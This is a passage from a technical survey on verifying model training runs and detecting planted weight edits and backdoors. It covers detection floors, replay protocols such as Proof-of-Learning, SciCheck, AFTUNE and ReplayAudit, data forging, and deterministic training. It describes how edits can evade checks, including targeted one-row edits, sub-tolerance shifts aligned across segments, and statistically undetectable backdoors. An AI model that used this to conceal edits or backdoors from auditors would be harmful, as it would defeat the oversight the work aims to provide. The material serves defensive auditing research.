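For a simple kind of noise, a verifier can calculate the detection floor without planting any edits. Suppose the release and the rerun have $d = 10^9$ weights, and the honest difference in each weight is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The norm of the noise is then close to

$$N = \sigma\sqrt{d} \approx 31{,}600\,\sigma$$

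The squared distance is the sum of $d = 10^9$ independent squared differences, each with mean $\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma^2$. The sum therefore has mean $d\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma^2$. With this many terms, the random variations largely cancel, so the standard deviation is only 0.0045 per cent of the mean.

An edit of length $e$ adds about $e^2$ to the squared distance, since it is almost perpendicular to the noise. It reaches three standard deviations when $e^2 = 3\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma^2$, which gives

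$$\frac{e}{N} = \sqrt{3\sqrt{2/d}} \approx 0.012$$

An edit of about 1.2 per cent of the noise norm therefore reaches the tolerance. With the tolerance set at three standard deviations, about one honest publisher in 740 fails the test. The test also misses an edit of this size half the time, because the noise is as likely to lower the total as to raise it. For the test to miss only one edit in 740, the edit must shift the total by six standard deviations, which requires an edit of 1.6 per cent of the noise norm.

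A verifier who knows the direction of the edit can do far better by measuring the difference along that direction alone. The noise there has standard deviation σ, however many weights the model has, so an edit of $3\sigma$ is enough:

$$\frac{e}{N} = \frac{3\sigma}{\sigma\sqrt{d}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{d}} \approx 0.0001$$

This is 0.01 per cent of the noise norm and about 1/120 of the floor for total distance. Testing a million candidate directions at the same overall false-alarm rate would raise the threshold only from $3\sigma$ to about $6\sigma$. But a billion-dimensional space has far too many directions to test, and only the publisher knows which one it used. The singular-value test is a compromise that assumes only that the edit has low rank.

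Both calculations assume that the verifier knows σ exactly and that σ is the same for every honest run. The total-distance test depends heavily on this assumption. If the noise norm varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 2 per cent, and three standard deviations are about 6 per cent. The smallest detectable edit then satisfies $e^2 = 0.06\,N^2$, so it rises to about 24 per cent of the noise norm. For a test along a known direction, a 1 per cent rise in σ moves the threshold only from $3\sigma$ to $3.03\sigma$.

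| Test | What the verifier must know | Edit at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance | Exact size of the noise | 1.2% of noise norm |
| Total distance, noise norm varies by 1% | Average size of the noise | 24% |
| Distance along one direction | Direction of the edit | 0.01% |

In the full rerun by Chang and colleagues, the noise was 1.34 times the norm of the weights, so 24 per cent of the noise is about a third of that norm. The backdoors of Garg and colleagues changed much smaller networks by at most 7 per cent.

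The 24 per cent figure is probably nearer to practice than the 1.2 per cent, because training moves many weights together. Eggen and colleagues warn that the resulting patterns could cause false alarms in a detector that assumes independent noise. If the noise were spread evenly over only $k$ independent directions, the squared distance would vary by a fraction $\sqrt{2/k}$ of its mean. A 1 per cent variation in the norm corresponds to 5,000 directions. The 6 per cent variation that Srivastava and colleagues measured between GPU types corresponds to about 120, although the smaller of their two networks has 23 million weights. Some of that variation may come from mixing different pairs of GPUs, but it is far larger than independent noise would produce.

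For some networks, no statistic can reliably distinguish backdoored models from honest ones. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) construct backdoors for a class of deep feedforward networks that leave the probability distribution of the model nearly unchanged, so even someone who sees every weight can't reliably detect them. If the probability of any event differs by at most $t$ between the honest and backdoored distributions, a test with false-alarm rate $α$ catches the backdoor with probability at most $α + t$, regardless of how many reruns the verifier makes.

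### What the publisher leaves open

The null distribution widens with each factor the verifier cannot hold fixed. A change of hardware widens it least, a new data order widens it more, and new initial weights widen it most.

For an average distance $N$ with standard deviation $s$, the argument above puts the floor at about $\sqrt{6Ns}$. Applied to the comparison in the appendix of Srivastava and colleagues, which averages ten pairs of models for each condition, it gives these floors:

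| What differed | Weight distance | Floor for weights | Output distance | Floor for outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU type | 1.1 ± 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.26 ± 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Data order | 133.2 ± 9 | 85 | 5.3 ± 0.03 | 0.98 |

A publisher who withholds the data order therefore raises the floor for weight edits about 125-fold. The floor for outputs rises only about fivefold, partly because output distances between models with different data orders varied so little. These figures are rough because ten pairs estimate a standard deviation only to within about 25%, and because the formula assumes that an edit's effect is perpendicular to the noise, which is less certain for outputs than for weights.

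Srivastava and colleagues argue from this comparison that a client who would accept a model trained with any data order has little to fear from a trainer who can only choose how certain numbers round. The argument depends on that restriction, because a trainer who edits weights directly can produce models that honest training could not. An edit of length 1.1 in a chosen direction can have a much larger effect than hardware noise of the same length.

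The gap between the effects of hardware and data order is sometimes smaller. In the full language-model runs of Chang and colleagues, hardware and software noise alone widened the null distribution almost as much as different seeds would.

New initial weights widen the spread between honest reruns more than a new data order does for some statistics but not others. Tang and colleagues measured a subtle form of similarity between models. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to prefer one animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. The student often picked up the preference, although the sequences contained no mention of an animal. The table gives the share of runs with 160-million-weight Pythia models in which the student's preference was stronger than every control student's.

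| Shared by teacher and student | Runs above every control |
|---|---|
| Everything (copies of one model) | 97% |
| Initial weights, not data order | 47% |
| Data order, not initial weights | 16% |
| Neither | 19% |

On this measure, shared initial weights still had a detectable effect when the data order changed. But in OLMo models trained on different text, the share was 37 per cent with or without shared initial weights. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak correlation also did not increase when models shared only their initial weights or only their data order. A verifier therefore has to measure the null for the specific statistic and model rather than borrow a ratio from another study.

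### A measured example from quantized models

Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute, but some transformations of a model raise the same problem and take less. One is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on ordinary computers. A model's developer may sign the full-precision weights, but many people download a quantized version that someone else made. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could confirm that such a version comes from the signed weights.

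In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in GGUF, the file format used by the program llama.cpp. Two contained no weight file. They searched the other 198 for a record of the four things needed to repeat the conversion: the source weights, the quantizer version, any calibration data, and the build environment (compiler, chip architecture and floating-point settings).

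None of the 198 recorded enough information, because neither the files nor the model descriptions gave the full build environment. This is partly because the file format has no field for it. The source weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, and 19 model descriptions named the llama.cpp release.

Some of the files can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories with unusually good records. They reproduced one using only the published descriptions. After they copied the number format of each block of weights from the published file and found the right compiler setting, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an Intel-type (x86) processor and five on an Arm processor. The file that didn't match on x86 came from an older release whose output also depended on the instruction set of the machine that built the program.

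Recomputing the calibration data from the same text and the same release reproduced none of its 186 entries exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005 per cent, but using the recomputed data changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

The compiler setting matters because some compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. The quantizer searches for the best scale for each small group of weights, and the different rounding occasionally makes it choose a different one. With fusion switched off, both types of processor gave identical results for each of the four formats in the main test. The effect on the model's perplexity was too small to distinguish from zero.

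If fusion is left on, the verifier needs a tolerance, and Liu and Tsai measured how well one would work. They expressed each change to a weight as a multiple of σ, the standard deviation of the weights in that weight's block. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the compiler setting changed 0.22 per cent of the weights, typically by 0.014σ. The smallest direct change to a weight's stored code, one quantization step, typically moves the weight by 0.27σ, about 20 times as much. They therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1σ.

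| Honest builds compared | Weights moved by more than 0.1σ |
|---|---|
| Two compiler settings on one Arm machine | 0.018% |
| The same, with calibration data | 0.034% |
| Build tuned to an x86 processor, against the reference | 0.13–0.19% |
| Published file, against Liu and Tsai's own rebuild | 0.13% |

With the tolerance set at 0.19 per cent, the largest value among five pairs of builds, the test caught every model in which at least 0.2 per cent of the weights had been moved by one step at random positions. It accepted the published file, which had been left out when the tolerance was set. Changes to just under 0.2 per cent of the weights, or about two million, could still go undetected. A verifier who knows which two environments to compare can use a tighter tolerance and cut that number to about 200,000.

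Five pairs is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all the environments in use, a sixth honest pair would have a one-in-six chance of diverging more than any of them. Liu and Tsai make no claim about the false-alarm rate beyond the pairs they tested, and they expect more room for tampering as the verifier allows for more environments.

A second statistic, the largest change to any weight, catches edits that make only a few large changes, which the count would miss. Honest builds reached at most 2.36σ, and moving a single weight as far as its format allows gave at least 2.40σ. Edits designed to avoid both large changes and many medium-sized ones could pass. Choosing the weights with the smallest steps hid about 4.7 million changes, though these were by design the ones with the least effect. Multiplying all the scales by 1.005 also passed and raised perplexity by 0.29 per cent,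 while multiplying them by 1.02 failed the test and ruined the model.

The most serious case was a targeted edit. In this model, the score of each possible next token is the product of the model's final internal vector and that token's row of weights. Liu and Tsai moved the weights in one row by a single step each, in the directions that raised the score for a chosen prompt, and skipped any weight whose step was larger than 0.1σ. The edited model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edit added nothing to the count of larger changes and passed every statistic. This kind of edit worked on two of the three prompts they tried. Only the publisher, not the verifier, knew which direction mattered, which explains the difference between the 0.01 per cent and 1.2 per cent floors above.

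Random sampling is an inefficient way to find edits this sparse. If someone alters 100 of the 27 million groups of weights in a model with 7 billion weights, the verifier has to recompute about 810,000 groups for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend making quantization exactly repeatable and comparing hashes. This check would still pass a malicious model if its publisher had quantized it honestly.

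Training is a harder case than quantization. Quantization handles each group of weights once, so a rounding difference in one group stays there. In training, the difference spreads. In Chang and colleagues' reruns, it had reached almost every part of the model after one step.

### How SciCheck sets its tolerance

SciCheck, a system by Nguyen and colleagues, sets its tolerance from a single reference run, which the verifier trains with the declared recipe. The tolerance is ten times the largest error in honest replays of that run.

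The factor of ten guards against false alarms. Without it, a new honest segment's error would exceed the largest of $n$ earlier errors about one time in $n+1$, and SciCheck rejects a run if any one of ten segments fails. But the factor also lets larger edits pass. The loosest tolerance was 0.84 of the distance that a segment covered, while the worst honest replay used to set it was off by 0.084 of that distance. An edit more than nine times as large as that error could pass even if the verifier replayed the segment that contained it.

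The result also depends on which reference run the verifier happens to get. For the image classifier, the replay check rejected 3 per cent of honest runs, but none in two follow-up experiments with new reference runs.

SciCheck also examines statistics that the publisher records at every step. The most useful is the effective signal, the squared average of the gradient's entries divided by their average square. If a cheating publisher flips the sign of a random fraction $s$ of the entries, the average shrinks by a factor of $1-2s$ while the squares stay the same, so

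$$\eta' \approx (1-2s)^2\,\eta$$

Flipping 10 per cent of the signs leaves 64 per cent of the signal, and flipping 30 per cent leaves 16 per cent. SciCheck rejects a run whose signal is below 40 per cent of the reference run's. In theory, this threshold catches runs with more than about 14 to 18 per cent of the signs flipped. In the experiments, it caught every run with 30 per cent flipped but few with 10 per cent.

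Nguyen and colleagues tested the whole system on 1,620 runs of three kinds of small network. It rejected every run with flipped gradients or corrupted training data. It also rejected 4.4 per cent of the image classifier's honest runs, but no honest runs of the other two networks. The only cheating it missed was in runs where the publisher had skipped part of the training and filled the gap with copies of earlier records. When 10 per cent of the run was missing, 31 to 47 per cent of these runs passed, mostly because none of the ten replayed segments fell in the gap. None passed when half was missing. The recorded statistics did not help to detect this kind of cheating because they came from genuine training.

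In another experiment, they tuned the statistical check, without any replay, to reject fewer than 5 per cent of honest runs. With reference runs not used in the tuning, the false-alarm rate rose to 5.2, 6.7 and 9.6 per cent for the three networks, mainly because a few reference runs were unusual.

SciCheck takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mostly because of the reference run. The largest network tested had about 500,000 weights, and none of the attacks was a backdoor or a direct edit to finished weights, so the high detection rates do not apply to the edits described in earlier sections.

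### Planted edits and full reruns

No published study appears to have planted edits in a pretrained language model and tested them against a set of full pretraining reruns. The closest experiment, in Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), used fine-tuning. LoRA adapters are small files of low-rank weight changes that users add to a base model. Lelle trained adapters to recognise malicious prompts, and backdoored some of them by adding mislabelled examples that contained a trigger phrase. With a base model of 1.5 billion weights, 25 such examples made the trigger work every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96 per cent.

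Lelle then compared backdoored adapters with clean ones trained from several seeds. The weight statistic measured how much the size of the changes varied across the parts of the model. It separated the two groups perfectly for the 1.5-billion-weight model. For a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, a backdoored adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and no similar statistic exceeded 70 per cent. In this larger model, the choice of seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

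That comparison had only four clean adapters, so a rank test could not give a p-value below 20 per cent. Some of the 19 poisoned adapters were trained on as few as three poisoned examples, so their backdoors may barely have worked. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters also failed at other ranks, catching no backdoors at rank 8 and flagging every clean adapter at rank 32. A behavioural test still worked on the larger model without adjustment, although it did best when its prompts contained words similar to the trigger.

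Tests that recompute only a small part of training give much clearer results. *PoTS* (2025) looks for backdoors by repeating single training steps of a language model and comparing the weights by L2 distance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has a client recompute parts of a fine-tuning job in protected hardware, and finds that meaningful tampering exceeds floating-point error by several orders of magnitude. Rounding differences have almost no time to grow in either test, so neither result shows how a tolerance would perform on a full rerun.

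Part of the missing experiment would need no new pretraining. The 25 MultiBERTs are public, so anyone could plant edits in a few of them and score the edited models against the rest. That would measure the smallest edit that can be detected when a publisher withholds its seeds. If the publisher releases them, the null distribution has to come from full reruns with the same seed. Chang and colleagues made only two such reruns, and a rank test with two reruns cannot give a p-value below 33 per cent.

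## Replaying short segments between checkpoints

Replaying a run one segment at a time, from one of the publisher's checkpoints to the next, avoids most of the noise that makes the detection floor so high for a whole run. However, the publisher has to keep a detailed record, and the verifier has to choose which segments to replay.

### Why a short replay is less noisy

Each replay starts from the publisher's own weights, so divergence from earlier steps drops out and only rounding errors within the segment count. Suppose each step adds an error $u$ in one direction and multiplies the existing error in that direction by $a$. After $k$ steps the error is

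$$u\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{k-1}) = u\,\frac{a^k - 1}{a - 1}$$

With $u$ = 0.0000001 and $a$ = 1.1, it is about 0.0001 after 50 steps, 0.014 after 100 and 1.6 after 150.

In a more general argument, Jia and colleagues treat each step as the exact update plus a random error drawn independently from the same distribution. On that assumption, the entropy of the training path (a measure of how uncertain it is) grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. The theorem gives the number of paths but not how far apart they end, so the paper's measurements are the better evidence.

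On a scale where 1 is the distance between unrelated models, the training library's deterministic mode lowered the error of a full ResNet-20 rerun from 0.955 to 0.569, still far above the 0.001 error from replaying a single step. The mode also slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. For ResNet-50, it didn't reduce the error at all. Replaying one pass through the data (390 steps) at a time with the ordinary software gave a smaller error than a full rerun in deterministic mode.

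### The Proof-of-Learning protocol

Jia and colleagues designed Proof-of-Learning for owners who need to prove that they trained a model, and for companies that hand out parts of a training job to workers they do not trust. During training, the publisher does the following:

1. Save the weights every $k$ steps.
2. For every step, record which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the learning rate and other settings.
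3. Encrypt the log so that only the verifier can read it, sign it, and publish it with a timestamp.

The verifier then checks the log:

1. Test whether the starting weights look like a fresh random draw. If training started from an existing model, ask for that model's own log.
2. Measure the distance between each pair of consecutive checkpoints.
3. In each pass through the data, select the $Q$ segments in which the weights moved furthest.
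4. For each selected segment, check the data hashes, load the first checkpoint and repeat the $k$ steps. Reject the log if the result is more than δ from the second checkpoint.

The tolerance has to satisfy

$$\max_t \varepsilon(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\varepsilon(t)$ is the error of an honest replay starting at step $t$ and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance between two independently trained models.

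The upper limit makes sense for disputes over ownership but is far too high for detecting weight edits. For ResNet-20, $d_{\text{ref}}$ is 71.4, so a δ of one tenth of that would be 7.1. By the rough conversion made earlier, the backdoors that Garg and colleagues planted in the same type of network had lengths of about 2 to 3.5, so a publisher could add a whole backdoor within a single segment. Jia and colleagues also suggest setting δ to the average size of a few ordinary updates, which would let through an edit as large as a training step.

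Single-step replays allow a much tighter tolerance but need far more storage. A ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, or 1.1 megabytes in 32-bit format. Saving the weights after each of the 78,000 steps would take about 84 gigabytes, compared with 0.2 gigabytes for one checkpoint per pass. Jia and colleagues halve the storage by saving 16-bit weights. They found that rounding adds very little error, but a replay from rounded weights will almost never match the next checkpoint bit for bit.

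Checking the largest moves is designed to catch a sudden jump in the log, such as where two unrelated runs were joined together. Checking the largest move in each of the 200 passes would find the jump, whereas checking 200 random steps out of 78,000 would have only a 1 in 390 chance of including it. But a segment with a small weight edit may not be among the largest moves, so this rule could leave the edit unchecked.

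Even light checking can expose much of a private dataset. If the verifier replays one step per pass, chosen at random, the chance that a given example appears in at least one replayed step is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{390}\right)^{200} \approx 0.40$$

The publisher would have to disclose about 40 per cent of the examples so that the verifier could repeat 0.26 per cent of the steps. False alarms also accumulate, as they do when a verifier tests several statistics. With 200 independent checks and a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate for each, an honest publisher would fail at least one check 18 per cent of the time.

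### Why one fixed tolerance is unsafe

The seven designers of Proof-of-Learning later co-wrote a critique of it, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). It points out that using a single δ means assuming the noise is the same at every step. The noise depends on the current weights and the training settings, so a δ wide enough for the noisiest step is too loose for the others.

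They call the tightest safe tolerance for one step the minimum threshold. Honest repetitions of the step from a given checkpoint scatter around an average update, and the share that falls within a distance $r$ of that average rises from 0 to 1 as $r$ grows. If the share rises continuously, the minimum threshold is the smallest $r$ at which it reaches a chosen value, such as 99 per cent. Any smaller tolerance would then reject more than 1 per cent of honest steps.

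Suppose the errors lie along one direction and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.001 at one step and 0.01 at another. The minimum tolerances for 99 per cent acceptance are then 0.0026 and 0.026. A verifier that uses one fixed tolerance for both steps must set it at 0.026, ten times the minimum for the first step.

Fang and colleagues also prove that there is a maximum threshold, above which the check accepts more than a chosen share of false updates. If the minimum is above the maximum, no threshold can keep both kinds of error below their chosen rates. The proofs do not give a way to calculate either threshold. The minimum depends on how noise is distributed at every step of honest training, for which there is no good model, and the maximum depends on the false updates the adversary chooses to make. How to construct an optimal check remains an open problem.

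As a partial remedy, they propose a tolerance that scales with the update:

$$\delta_t = \alpha \,\min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

Here $g$ is the update in the log, $g'$ is the verifier's recomputed update and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 1$, the two updates must point within 60 degrees of each other. Fang and colleagues report that this setting stopped all the false logs known at the time. It still leaves room for weight edits, because the logged update can differ from the recomputed one by almost the full length of an update.

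Fang and colleagues produced false logs that passed under the original rules. They did this for several settings of the check, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attempts needed. They aimed to claim credit for someone else's model rather than to conceal an edit, but their result shows that an accepted log does not prove the model was trained as recorded.

They attribute part of the problem to checking only some of the segments. Checking a subset is enough only if the subset is representative, meaning that it contains at least one invalid update whenever the full run does. Nobody knows how to find a representative subset smaller than the full run. Selecting updates by size also lets a publisher who knows the rule influence which segments the verifier checks.

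### False claims about the training data

A training log also lists the examples in every batch. In data forging, the publisher keeps the real checkpoints from training but falsifies this list, naming different examples that would have produced almost the same updates. A publisher might do this to deny having used private or copyrighted material.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes both sides of the debate over whether forging works. Thudi and colleagues proved that for any tolerance above zero, the probability that forging succeeds approaches 1 as batch size grows. They and others then built practical attacks and claimed that no verifier could tell the resulting errors from ordinary numerical noise.

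To test that claim, Suliman and colleagues measured honest replay errors for fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks trained on tables, images and text. The forged updates had larger errors, often by several orders of magnitude. A verifier who sets δ no higher than the honest replay error would therefore reject them, but one who picks a looser δ for convenience might accept them. The result covers existing attacks and does not rule out better ones.

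Baluta and colleagues argued for a tolerance of zero because floating-point arithmetic is deterministic, and proved that existing attacks cannot produce an exact match. Suliman and colleagues accept this standard when the verifier has the original hardware and software, but consider it unrealistic otherwise. They also studied whether exact forgeries could exist. For fully connected networks, the problem becomes a system of linear equations that may have infinitely many solutions. Most are useless to a forger, because a real image has pixel values from 0 to 255 and a standard label. They conjecture that finding a solution that meets these constraints may be computationally infeasible.

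Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable substitutes are. For an example made up of $d$ numbers, they show that under certain smoothness conditions the volume of substitutes matching a gradient to within $\epsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $r$ is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the example hardly changes the gradient. If $d - r$ is 100, making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller reduces this bound by a factor of $10^{50}$. Finding a substitute by chance is then practically impossible. A forger would search deliberately, however, and a small volume does not prove that such a search must fail. Dixit and colleagues argue that the results would look unlike real data, so statistical tests on the claimed batches could expose them.

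### How small allowances add up

Even if every segment passes, the final weights can be far from those of an honest run. Each replay starts from a logged checkpoint that already includes any earlier deviations, so it measures only the deviation added in that segment.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, and the tolerance allows each one to shift the weights by 0.1 per cent of their norm. If all the shifts point in the same direction, they add up to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 per cent of the norm. If their directions are random, they are nearly perpendicular to one another, and by Pythagoras the total is $\sqrt{1000}$ × 0.1, or about 3.2 per cent.

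These totals leave out the effect of later training, which can amplify or damp each shift. The next table assumes that every segment multiplies the existing displacement by a constant factor.

| Factor per segment | Total if all shifts align | Total if directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 3.2% |
| 1.001 | 172% | 5.6% |

The largest ResNet-20 backdoor described earlier changed the weights by about 7 per cent of their norm. Without amplification or damping, 70 aligned segments would be enough to move the weights that far.

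Shorter segments do not necessarily reduce the total displacement allowed over a run, because the tolerance applies to each segment and there are more of them. With single-step replays and a tolerance equal to the measured error of 0.001, the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run would permit a total displacement of 78 times the distance between unrelated models. This figure is rough because the measured error is rounded to three decimal places, but it shows that the tolerance for one segment puts no useful limit on the whole run. Longer segments reduce the total allowance if honest error grows more slowly than segment length, and increase it if error grows faster.

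A verifier who replays every segment can look for aligned shifts by adding up the signed differences. Random errors partly cancel, so the sum of 1,000 of them should be about 32 times as long as one error, compared with 1,000 times for aligned shifts. Honest errors may also partly align if the verifier's chip rounds differently from the publisher's, so the verifier would first have to measure that alignment on honest runs.

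Requiring a replay to match the original run exactly prevents small shifts from accumulating, because the tolerance is zero. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives this accumulation as a reason for requiring identical bits.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a run has $N$ steps, of which $b$ are invalid, and the verifier checks $s$ different steps at random. There are $\binom{N}{s}$ ways to choose $s$ steps, and $\binom{N-b}{s}$ of them avoid every invalid step. The chance of selecting at least one is therefore

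$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-b}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

When only one step is invalid, this reduces to $s/N$, so a verifier that checks 10 of 200 steps has a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

| Steps checked out of 200 | 1 invalid step | 5 invalid steps | 10 invalid steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 50 | 25% | 77% | 95% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 190 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

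Sampling works well against a publisher who skips many steps to save money. A weight edit is harder to find because it may need only one invalid step. As Xia and colleagues note, later steps can be valid even though they start from altered weights. The altered values remain in the model, but replaying those later steps does not reveal them.

A check with a tolerance can also miss an edit even when it covers the right step. If an edit exceeds δ only half the time, checking 10 of 200 steps catches it 2.5 per cent of the time.

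Replaying every segment takes about as much computation as training the model once, which is much less than retraining it dozens of times to estimate a null distribution. Each segment has its own starting checkpoint, so the verifier can replay many of them at once on different machines.

If the verifier samples segments, the publisher must not know in advance which ones will be selected. In the design by Xia and colleagues, the publisher first commits to hashes of every step in the log. A public service publishes random numbers at fixed times, and the first number published after the commitment determines the selection. The publisher can't then change the log to suit the selection without breaking the hashes.

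### Covering every link

The replays form a chain from the initial weights to the released file, and one unchecked link is enough to hide an edit.

**Initial weights.** The statistical test in Proof-of-Learning compares the values in each layer with the declared random distribution. It detected training in ResNet-20 after seven steps on average, when accuracy was still close to guessing. But it checks only how often different values occur, so it would miss a pattern in their arrangement. The hash comparison with a public seed, described earlier, would catch such a pattern. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own record, because the publisher could have edited it beforehand.

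**Joins between segments.** The state at the end of one segment must have the same hash as the state at the start of the next. Otherwise a publisher could supply two versions of a checkpoint, one for each replay. Besides the weights, the state that Xia and colleagues save includes the optimiser's running averages and step counters, the state of the random-number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data.

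A publisher can train honestly, let the verifier replay every segment, and then edit the final weights before release. Replay would not detect this edit, because no training step connects the last checkpoint to the released file. Copying a file involves no rounding, so the verifier can check that the hashes of the last checkpoint and the released file match, with no tolerance for differences. Xia and colleagues include the hash of the final weights in the sealed record for this purpose. If the publisher converts the weights to a smaller format before release, the verifier has to repeat the conversion exactly before comparing hashes.

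### Auditing a model the client cannot see

Providers that fine-tune proprietary models for customers usually do not hand over the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, a system that lets the customer audit the fine-tuning without receiving them. The replay runs at the provider's site in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the provider cannot tamper with. The replay reads the weights but reports only the result to the customer.

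These environments have too little memory for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the job by layer as well as by time. One block might cover four layers for eight steps. The provider records the activations and gradients that pass between neighbouring groups of layers, and the weights and optimiser state at the start and end of each block. It sends hashes of this data to the customer. The environment then replays a block, checks the recorded data against the hashes, and accepts the computed values if they are within a tolerance of the recorded ones.

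For Llama-3.1-8B, recording added 18 to 36 per cent to the training time and took 131 to 201 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 examples. Replaying a block took 21 to 76 seconds, compared with 63 seconds for the whole unrecorded job. Several environments can check different blocks in parallel.

The calculated detection rates depend strongly on the type of cheating. Checking 5 per cent of the blocks gives a 99.3 per cent chance of catching a provider who skips half of the steps. If the provider instead alters a tenth of the weights at a single step, the change can fit inside one four-layer block, so the customer may have to check half of the blocks for a 50 per cent chance of finding it.

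The tolerance tests gave different results for training and for running the finished model. In training, the gap between tampering and honest error remained wide even with 16-bit numbers. Replaying the altered blocks also exposed backdoors made with BadEdit. These results compare the size of a complete attack with the error in one block, so they do not rule out an attack divided among many blocks. If a backdoor needed a shift 1,000 times the tolerance, 1,000 shifts in the same direction, each within the tolerance, could in principle produce it without failing any check.

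When AFTUNE checks the answers of a finished model, 16-bit arithmetic is too noisy. In many configurations, changes to the activations that were large enough to alter the answer were within or close to the error of an honest run. Using 32-bit numbers reduced that error by three to four orders of magnitude, to well below the smallest change that altered the answer.

### ReplayAudit

ReplayAudit, built by Xia and colleagues, requires the replay to match the trainer's record exactly. It covers fine-tuning with LoRA adapters and gives the auditor access to the weights and data. In separate tests of the replay method, Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit. The auditor had the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. Under those conditions, replaying an edited segment would expose a change of any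 size, and auditors could use hashes to settle a dispute over where two records first differ.

To test the whole system, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps and saved a checkpoint every five. They planted a false report of the loss at step 19, a false report of the size of the update at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random after the seal. The first seven passed. The eighth was step 35, where the logged update size was zero but the replayed one was 0.085. The audit stopped there after 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training. It had not reached step 51 or caught the false loss report. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 detected both problems.

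ReplayAudit tries to improve on uniform sampling by ranking steps according to how unusual their reported loss changes and update sizes are. It assigns about 80 per cent of the checks to the top 15 per cent of steps, capped at the number of steps in that group. Whether this helps depends on how unusual the cheating makes those reported values. Across six runs of 200 steps, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with a quadrupled learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

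Xia and colleagues then timed audits on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They calculated how many checks each method needed for at least a 90 per cent chance of selecting a bad step in a 100-step run, and performed that many on an honest run.

| Planted cheating | Checks, uniform | Checks, guided | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
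| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

None of the five skipped updates was among the 15 steps in the top group, so the 15 checks there could not find any. The guided audit therefore needed more checks in total and took 38 per cent longer. The savings in the other two rows are optimistic, because Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using their knowledge of the planted steps. A real auditor would not know how many bad steps there were or how they ranked.

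The language-model experiments did not include direct weight edits. A small edit might hardly change the loss or the size of the update. The publisher also reports both values and could report them falsely, since sealing only prevents later changes. An auditor looking for weight edits therefore has little reason to expect guided sampling to beat uniform sampling.

Preparing for exact replay also slows training. For the 7-billion-weight model, recording and exact repetition together made each step 13 to 50 per cent slower than ordinary training, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. Almost all of the delay came from the GPU programs that fix the order of operations. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1 per cent.

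## Making training and inference repeat exactly on the same hardware

A verifier can set the tolerance to zero only if an honest rerun reproduces every bit. To make that possible, the publisher has to control how the software and hardware carry out each calculation, as well as fix the random seeds, and record these choices so that the verifier can copy them.

### What has to match

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging system that ByteDance uses for training language models. The system compares two runs bit for bit, so the researchers first had to remove every harmless source of difference. The table follows their list of controls.

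| What must match | How to fix it |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | Seed every generator, including those for initial weights, dropout and data loading |
| Data position | Fix the shuffling and record which example comes next |
| Kernel choice | Turn off autotuning, and use the same library versions and number-format settings |
| Order of sums on one GPU | Use kernels that always add in the same order |
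| Order of sums between GPUs | Fix the communication algorithm, the network layout and the grouping of gradients into messages |
| Machine layout | Use the same type and number of GPUs, and divide the model among them in the same way |
| State after a restart | Restore the optimiser's averages, random-number states, data position and schedule counters along with the weights |

Some of these settings are easy to overlook. NVIDIA's matrix library, for example, can use a different amount of scratch memory when several tasks run at once, which can change the order of additions. Restarting from a checkpoint can also break repeatability. In one ByteDance run, a naming error in the checkpoint code reset an optimiser counter to zero, and the resumed run diverged at its first step.

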